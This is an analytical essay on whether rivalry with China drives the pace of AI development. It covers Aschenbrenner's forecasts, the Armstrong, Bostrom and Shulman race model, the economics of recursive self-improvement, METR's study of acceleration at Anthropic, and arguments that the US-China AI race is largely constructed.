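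US policy since September 2026 has combined competition with some diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. On 29 September the leaders of six American technology companies signed a one-page safety accord with the White House. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS, 2026) reports that the accord asks for internal controls, safety teams, independent audits and board oversight, but the government cannot enforce it and Trump called it only morally binding. By 2 October, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

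The Pentagon's agreements resemble the loosest version of Aschenbrenner's project, in which the companies become defence contractors. None of the other measures merges companies, moves their researchers to a secure site or pays for their datacentres. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) has already scored some of his other predictions, but it is too early to call this one wrong, because he always expected Washington to act late and suddenly, as it did with Covid and the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, more than two years passed before a full-scale bomb project began. However, this comparison does not help distinguish a government that is slow to act from one that never will.

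*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* goes further and disputes the logic. It accepts as plausible that companies will reach AGI by spending far more on compute and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but argues that a government takeover need not follow. Governments often depend on technology bought from private companies, and Washington has so far treated AI the same way.

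### A lead that pays for safety

Aschenbrenner relies on a long American lead to leave time for a safety pause. He dismisses a treaty as fanciful, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage in a few months. He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win.

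*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the link between lead and safety mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chooses 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

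Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, a number from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's abilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by a lead L and chooses a safety level s, and the enmity is e. The second team can respond in two ways:

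- **Let the leader win.** The leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e, so it can expect s × (1 − e).
- **Overtake the leader.** The second team starts L behind, so it has to choose a safety level slightly below s − L. It then wins and can expect slightly less than s − L.

Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s − L ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

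A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity fell to 0.2, the same lead would allow complete safety.

The formula supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead leaves room for safety, but halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. The derivation also shows that the second team's enmity is what matters, because that team decides whether to overtake. The leader's safety therefore depends on how much the second team fears the leader's victory. Aschenbrenner would wait until the race is effectively over to promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits. In the model, the same promise would do more good during the race if China believed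 it, though getting China to believe it might be the hardest part.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the competition can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The range of abilities is how much skill can vary between teams relative to what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with enmity 1 and an ability range of 2 | Chance of disaster with enmity 0.5 and an ability range of 0.5 |
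|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own position or their rivals'. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether the race is close, but a leader that sees a competitor right behind it will give up almost all its precautions. Whether it is safer for each team to know only about itself or for every team to know everything depends on the circumstances, and the latter can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Better intelligence about a rival could therefore make governments less careful if it revealed a close race. But secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

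More competitors usually increase the danger. With the settings in the table's first column, and when every team knows every other team's ability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This fits Aschenbrenner's wish to merge the American companies. It also means those companies could push each other into taking risks even without competition from China, although they presumably fear one another's success less than Beijing's.

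The model reduces the race to a single round, gives every team the same enmity and assumes that less safety always means more speed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead treats the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. The 2013 model is also less informative about the pace of progress than its title suggests. It fixes each team's ability from the start, so rivalry can speed up a team only by making it less careful. It therefore cannot show whether fear of China would bring in more money, chips or researchers.

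### When belief is enough

The formula for the leader's safety assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is. A leader that misjudges its lead will also misjudge how cautious it can be while staying ahead. Suppose enmity is 1 and America's true lead is 0.8, but officials in Washington think it is 0.2. They will accept an 80% chance of disaster when they could have had 20%, though China has done nothing to cause the increase.

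Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the think tank RAND, warn that if countries expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they could enter an all-out race that would threaten America's own security. Their alternative, "AGI Rideout", is to make America's AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces. A country that could withstand a rival reaching AGI first would have less reason to take risks in the race.

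*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar criticism of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner says he is describing the world, but the paper argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, questions whether there is a single race. US policy assumes one finish line and one winner, but he argues that the two countries are on different paths to AI leadership.

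Belief in a race can persuade people to skip a safety test, but it cannot build a power station or make a training method work. Talk of a race has also not yet been enough to produce the government project that Aschenbrenner expected. Officials may mean something milder by the word. A government will say it wants to win whether it wants its companies to sell the most chips and set technical standards or thinks that coming second means being conquered. Only a government that fears conquest has a reason to accept an 80% chance of disaster.

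## The view that automated research sets the pace

Another group of forecasters thinks the speed of a takeoff depends mainly on what happens inside AI companies, though a frightened government can add money and urgency. Once AI does enough of the work of AI research, each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner. On this view, rivalry with China could affect who reaches a takeoff first and how careful they are, but research would accelerate without it.

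### How AI speeds up its own development

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Some economists are less sure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the process into steps, any of which could turn out to be weak:

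1. Researchers, helped by AI, find better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of training compute.
3. The more capable model does more of the research, so the next improvements come sooner.

Progress also makes further progress harder, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues compare these effects using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The total strength of the loop is a + (b × c), where:

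- a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the discovery of new ones
- b is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities
- c is the effect of AI's capabilities on the discovery of new algorithms.

If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no researchers or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless the company keeps adding them. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so the loop helps but cannot sustain itself. If better models raise c to 1.4, the total becomes 0.4 + (0.5 × 1.4) = 1.1, and the loop can sustain itself.

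A shortage of compute for experiments is the main thing that might keep c low. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but a company has only enough chips to test twice as many, most of the ideas will have to wait. A shortage of good data or human judgement could have a similar effect, so Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

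In a rough estimate for September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9% per point. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%. They stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising.

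If fast progress still depends on a growing supply of chips and people, somebody has to pay for them, and a government worried about China might be willing to. The more automated research speeds up further AI research, the less progress depends on such funding.

### A takeoff model without a rival

*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's three-stage model. The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also needs what the forecasters call research taste, or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress fizzles out.

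Research taste matters so much because faster coding helps little once chips for experiments run short, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The forecasters therefore ask whether better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research take less time than the last. With their median settings, each doubling would instead take 20% longer. The doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took roughly 70% as long as the one before.

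If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months at the *AI 2027* rate, but about 45 months if each took 20% longer than the one before. In practice, extra compute and better coding would shorten both times.

The model's main inputs are the leading project's compute, its human workforce, how well AI can code, how good the AI's research taste is, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. None of these represents a foreign rival. If China pooled its chips or stole a model, the forecast for the American leader would stay the same unless someone changed the leader's compute or staff to reflect it.

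Rivalry could affect the pace of AI progress even if a model leaves it out, because it could influence the model's inputs, most obviously compute. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, investment pays for the compute that makes AI more capable, so anything that attracts investors could speed up progress. The AI Futures Project's model takes the growth of compute as given, without modeling why anyone pays for it.

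The December 2025 model put full coding automation about five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Slower projected growth in the leading project's compute and workforce accounted for about one year of the difference, and a smaller projected effect from early automation accounted for about two. As a rough estimate, a political change that altered spending by a similar amount might move the date by about a year.

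Rivalry could also influence how companies use their compute. A company can use its best models and chips to serve customers or to do more AI research. Fear of falling behind is a reason to choose research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

The forecasts also leave out any decision to slow down. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assumed AI companies would go as fast as technically feasible. The model can therefore show how fast research might go if nobody slows it down, but it can't show whether China is the reason nobody slows it down.

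### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had little evidence about how strong the loop was inside a leading company. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed study so far, which examined Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

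METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The measurement included unreleased Anthropic models, each dated from when most employees could use it. Including them mattered because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate.

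METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on an overall figure of about two.

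The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One said researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

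AI was also still mostly helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

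Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

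### How much faster researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

*AI 2027* assumes that algorithms supply half of ordinary progress and compute supplies the other half. If so, and if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as usual for total progress to double, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

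Finding those algorithms takes research work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, research work has to increase by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people are not good at judging how fast they would have worked without a tool they use all day.

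In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption about chips. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because the compute used to train a finished model is separate from the compute used to test ideas.

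In Tadepalli's formula, progress in algorithms is proportional to research work raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. If research work grows tenfold, progress becomes about 3.5 times faster if compute stays the same and ten times faster if compute also grows tenfold. AI may still have started the acceleration in the second case, but much of the extra speed depends on someone buying chips. Rivalry could therefore affect the pace more than one would infer from METR's 80%.

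### From a doubling to a forecast of 2027

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI fits the arithmetic, since 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%. *AI 2027* reaches that speed around April 2027, so Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the team's model.

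The team then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
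| Keep only the simulations from their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement gives the forecasts less support than it appears to. If Anthropic's progress since late 2025 turns out to be unusual, most of the dates in the table will be too early.

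Their forecasts had been moving earlier for some time before this. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it moved again to November 2027. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The reasons they gave in April included faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI could complete and the impressive performance of a new Anthropic model, but not China. The November update describes China as a country that could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

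By August the forecasters' favourite method was to extrapolate from how much AI was speeding up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, and the calculation uses no information about China.

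### What one company's progress can show

Anthropic's progress accelerated without the Chinese centralisation that *AI 2027* dates to mid-2026. The speed-up began in about October 2025, more than six months before that date, which also counts against centralisation as a cause. AI research can therefore become about twice as fast without a Chinese national project.

This is consistent with *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain also speeds up before China does anything dramatic. It is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's expectation that commercial development would come first. Progress at twice the usual rate is far below the 25-fold or 1,000-fold multipliers later in *AI 2027*. Companies may be able to reach the first stage with their own money but need a government's help with power stations and chips to go much further.

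It is also unclear whether other companies have accelerated as much. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's abilities, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than other companies do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's version of the index might differ from Epoch's because Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress on Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. Todd thinks the coding tasks are more relevant to the feedback loop.

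Progress also seems to be accelerating across the wider industry, but for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research, so this finding is weak evidence for the feedback loop and no better as evidence for the importance of China.

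Anthropic's experience shows that the automated research loop can start without a Chinese national project, but not that the rest of the industry is on the same path or that Anthropic would have worked as fast if nobody had worried about China.

### Competition and profit at home

Revenue gives companies a reason to build better AI even without a foreign rival. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's overall annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had continued to do so past $10 billion.

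The same ability also speeds up research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because more code is not always better code. Even so, a company trying to sell the best programming tool will end up with much of what it needs to automate its own research. It has to choose between pleasing customers and speeding up AI development only when the two compete for the same chips.

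Profit can also strengthen the loop. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI produces more economic output, which pays for more compute and data. This could relieve the shortages that would otherwise slow research, without government funding.

The redactions in METR's report offer some evidence of competition between companies. Anthropic said they were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The redactions show Anthropic protecting a research advantage much as any business would, but they don't prove that it worries only about American competitors, since "other AI developers" could include DeepSeek as well as OpenAI.

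In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Scripps News described the contrast in its headline, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A company that wants everyone to slow down may still be unwilling to do so alone, because its competitors would take its customers and staff. American competitors are enough to create this problem, and they probably contribute more to it day to day than Chinese ones do, since they are closer to Anthropic's level and sell to the same customers.

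### Whether fear of China pays for the speed

One objection is that American companies compete in conditions that fear of China helped to create. Investors might put in more money if they expect Washington to protect a strategic industry. Officials might approve power stations faster or leave AI unregulated to win the race. If so, China could be affecting the pace even though nobody at Anthropic thinks about it when choosing an experiment.

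The evidence that fear of China drives US AI development is weakest for funding. Revenue growing tenfold a year is reason enough to invest in AI. If fear of China were the main reason for the investment, the US government would presumably be paying for some of the companies' datacentres, but none of the measures described earlier does that.

The speed-up would also require a lot of extra compute. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a company with 20% less compute for experiments would improve its algorithms only about 10% more slowly. To halve the rate, it would have to lose almost 80% of that compute. These figures leave out training compute and any effect on hiring, so they understate what a real funding cut would do. Still, fear of China could explain a doubling of the rate on its own only if it were responsible for most of the industry's chips.

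Fear of China could more plausibly affect the pace through electricity. A company with plenty of money can still wait years for a grid connection, and an appeal to national security may persuade officials when an appeal to profit does not. Companies with so many paying customers would want the power anyway, but fear of China can help them get it sooner, which would matter more as datacentres grew.

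The objection is most convincing on regulation. The Trump administration talks about winning a race and relies mainly on voluntary measures. But companies also have commercial reasons to resist regulation, and a government that generally prefers light rules might have made the same choice without a Chinese rival. The possible effect is much larger than with chips, because a binding limit on automated research could stop the loop altogether. Fear of China is speeding up AI in this way only if Washington would otherwise have imposed such a limit.

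## The view that China is not racing to superintelligence

Several writers think American fear of China is largely mistaken, but even a mistaken fear could influence American decisions. These writers argue that China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, and that Americans have invented most of the race to superintelligence. They also warn that the United States could start a real race by acting as if one were already under way.

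The best-known version of this argument is *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge University. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this conclusion and add that a race could end in American defeat, war or humanity losing control of AI, so it would be reckless to provoke China into a race it has not joined.

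### Whether both countries are trying to win

The argument starts from a point that Amadori and colleagues quote: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its decisions about the most advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else, so wanting a large and profitable AI industry does not by itself count as racing.

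They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would bring a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other country is racing or probably will. Ó hÉigeartaigh challenges the last assumption with his claim about China. Someone could accept the other three and still see no urgent need to race if no other country was trying to win.

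By this definition, even the US government is probably not racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that thought losing the race meant being conquered would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to win. Some of President Trump's advisers have also rejected the idea that AGI is near. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that one of them, David Sacks, defined winning as the world running on American technology. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies.

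AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that many people may be building AI very fast even if going fast is not in their own interest. Only the claim that racing is in their interest would justify giving up on an agreement, because it implies that rivals will race whatever anyone offers them.

### The evidence about China

Ó hÉigeartaigh bases his conclusion on Chinese leaders' public statements and on where the country's money and computing power go. He and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon. In spring 2026, Transformer found no reference to AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, and no concerted effort to centralise computing power.

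Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum looked for signs of a race more generally. In 2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced AI, researchers still moving between companies and countries, and many leading developers giving away their model weights. They thought all of this would be quite unlikely in a race. The open weights are the weakest evidence against a race, since a country that is behind might give its models away to win users while still trying to catch up.

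These works support one another less than they seem to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote one of the two papers on racing and co-wrote the other. Both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of China, and one of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article. If his account is wrong, most of these works are wrong about China too.

In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely examines the evidence behind claims that China is racing. When the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a government AGI programme in November 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for support and found that it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it.

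He also checked China's 2017 AI plan, which Americans often cite because it set a goal of leading the world by 2030. Its target for the industry's size was about $190 billion, only a little above the $155 billion the data company Statista was projecting for China anyway. That suggests ordinary industrial ambition rather than a plan to transform the balance of power.

Lovely does not claim to have proved that China isn't racing. But the commission wanted to persuade Congress, so it had every reason to publish any good evidence it had, unless that evidence was secret. Its silence is therefore some evidence that China wasn't racing, though it reflects only what was known in late 2024.

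### Who tells the story

American companies have often used the threat of China to ask for money or oppose regulation. Transformer gives examples going back almost a decade. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

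Politicians of both parties now talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples from a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". The paper argues that this rhetoric has led the United States to sacrifice regulation.

The story may still be true. A company can profit from a true warning, and some of the people giving this one sincerely believe it. Their motives are a reason to ask for evidence, as Lovely did.

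Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made people in China, too, anxious about falling behind, both in technology and in strategic competition. It also raised fears for the regime's security, and the government responded by regulating generative AI. So the first result of China's worry about the American lead was more control over AI companies, which is almost the opposite of what one would expect in a race.

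### How the story could come true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that starts out false but makes people act in ways that make it true. A race with China could begin like this:

1. American officials fear that China will reach AGI first, so they restrict its access to technology and talk about winning.
2. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, and that holding back would be dangerous.
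3. China puts more money and effort into AI and becomes less willing to cooperate.
4. American officials see this as proof that they were right, and go back to the first step with more confidence.

Good evidence supports the first step. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, American officials went from worrying about the misuse of AI in general to worrying about China in particular in 2021 and 2022, including that it might reach AGI first. In October 2022 they imposed sweeping export controls.

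There is less evidence for the second step. The US government released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, during a major AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes how race language could weaken the people who wanted caution, even if it never changed a leader's mind.

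On the third step, China has responded to the chip controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that they are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back, and UTS (2025) expected a harder push for self-sufficiency in everything from software to chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. But making its own chips does not show that China is racing to AGI, since it would want a secure supply even if it only planned to use AI in factories and hospitals.

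The export controls might make China keener to race, but they also make it harder for China to do so. According to IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

The fourth step came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right. But R1 was a company's product, so its release was not evidence that the Chinese government had started racing.

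History offers some support for the whole loop. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites nuclear weapons and the space race as the clearest cases of one country's project provoking another's. In the nuclear case, though, the United States had built the bomb and used it on two cities, so the case is better evidence that a working superweapon would alarm a rival than that speeches and export controls would do so.

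### How much restraint would have to achieve

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain why provocation matters so much. Each country chooses whether to race, and a higher number means a better result for that country. They start with numbers that a supporter of racing might choose, then lower the value of both countries racing because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because a lead might not bring dominance.

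| What happens | Value to a country, according to supporters of racing | Value after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |

With the supporters' numbers, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that this is no longer true after their changes. They are right, but only because racing and not racing are now equally good if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is still better. A country with no influence over its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing, and might gain.

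The case for restraint in this game depends on restraint making the rival less likely to race. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China will race if the United States does. With the changed numbers, racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 to the United States. Holding back is worth more only if the chance of China racing then falls below 60%. With the supporters' numbers, the chance would have to fall below about 27%.

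Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact values seriously. They also allow that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between the two countries were worth less than 0, restraint could be better even if China were certain to race. Otherwise, the disagreement is about how much American behaviour affects China's.

### Provoked, or coming anyway

If China did start a national AGI project, critics of the race would say that America had provoked it, and China hawks would say that it would have happened anyway. The timing might not show who was right. The October 2022 export controls came the month before ChatGPT, so China's reaction over the following year could have been to either. Causes will probably remain hard to separate, because powerful new models alarm both governments at once.

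The project's purpose would help show what prompted it. Export controls give China a reason to make chips, while an impressive American model gives it a reason to pool its researchers and compute to train a better one. If China pooled its researchers and compute while it could still buy plenty of foreign chips, the controls would be a less likely cause.

If Washington relaxed its controls and softened its language, and China then cut back its project, that would be strong evidence that American policy had provoked the project. If China carried on, that would be much weaker evidence against provocation, since large projects are hard to stop once they have money, staff and political backing. If several countries that the United States has not restricted started AGI projects at about the same time as China, the technology itself would be the more likely explanation for China's project.

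If the two countries do end up in a race, it could be hard to say who started it. American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, in response to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Beijing may have meant that plan as industrial policy, but it came five years before the US export controls on chips.

### A late start

Perhaps the most serious reply is that a country's intentions can change much faster than its capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern accepts that China isn't racing, and says in a comment reprinted by Obsolete that China expects to catch up a few years after anything important happens. But if the United States reached AGI first, Gwern thinks Xi Jinping would realise his mistake, declare a national emergency and start racing. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern challenges American hawks to explain what they would do with a lead of a year or two before China caught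 up.

Gwern's account of China relies on Steve Hsu, who had described his meetings there with officials, investors and researchers. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* quotes a passage from Hsu that is less reassuring than Gwern's account. In it, Hsu describes national plans for datacentres, chips and electricity, and confidence that China will not fall far behind in the race for AGI. Even if China is not racing, those plans would leave it well prepared to start.

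A government that panicked after years of complacency might also skip precautions to catch up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a trailing team can win only by being less careful than the leader. But if it is so far behind that dropping every precaution would not be enough, it has no reason to drop them. A late start is therefore most dangerous when the gap is small, and according to the Lowy Institute, Chinese companies are probably well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

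A late starter also has safer ways to catch up. It can copy methods the leader has already shown to work, or train its models on the leader's outputs. It would be less reckless if these methods were fast enough to calm its government.

### Open ambitions and secret programmes

Another objection is that the heads of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say openly that they want to build AGI. Transformer answers that these companies have invested far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about what AGI is, and several prominent ones think it will need a body.

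Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition if companies cannot buy the chips they want. The critics also need to apply the same standard to both countries. If the American race is between companies, Chinese companies trying to build AGI are in it as well, even if they are behind and their government has other priorities. But these companies' ambitions do not show that Beijing would concentrate the country's resources on helping them win.

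Finally, China might be racing in secret. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they say that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". The harder a secret programme would be to hide, the more strongly the lack of visible evidence suggests that there isn't one.

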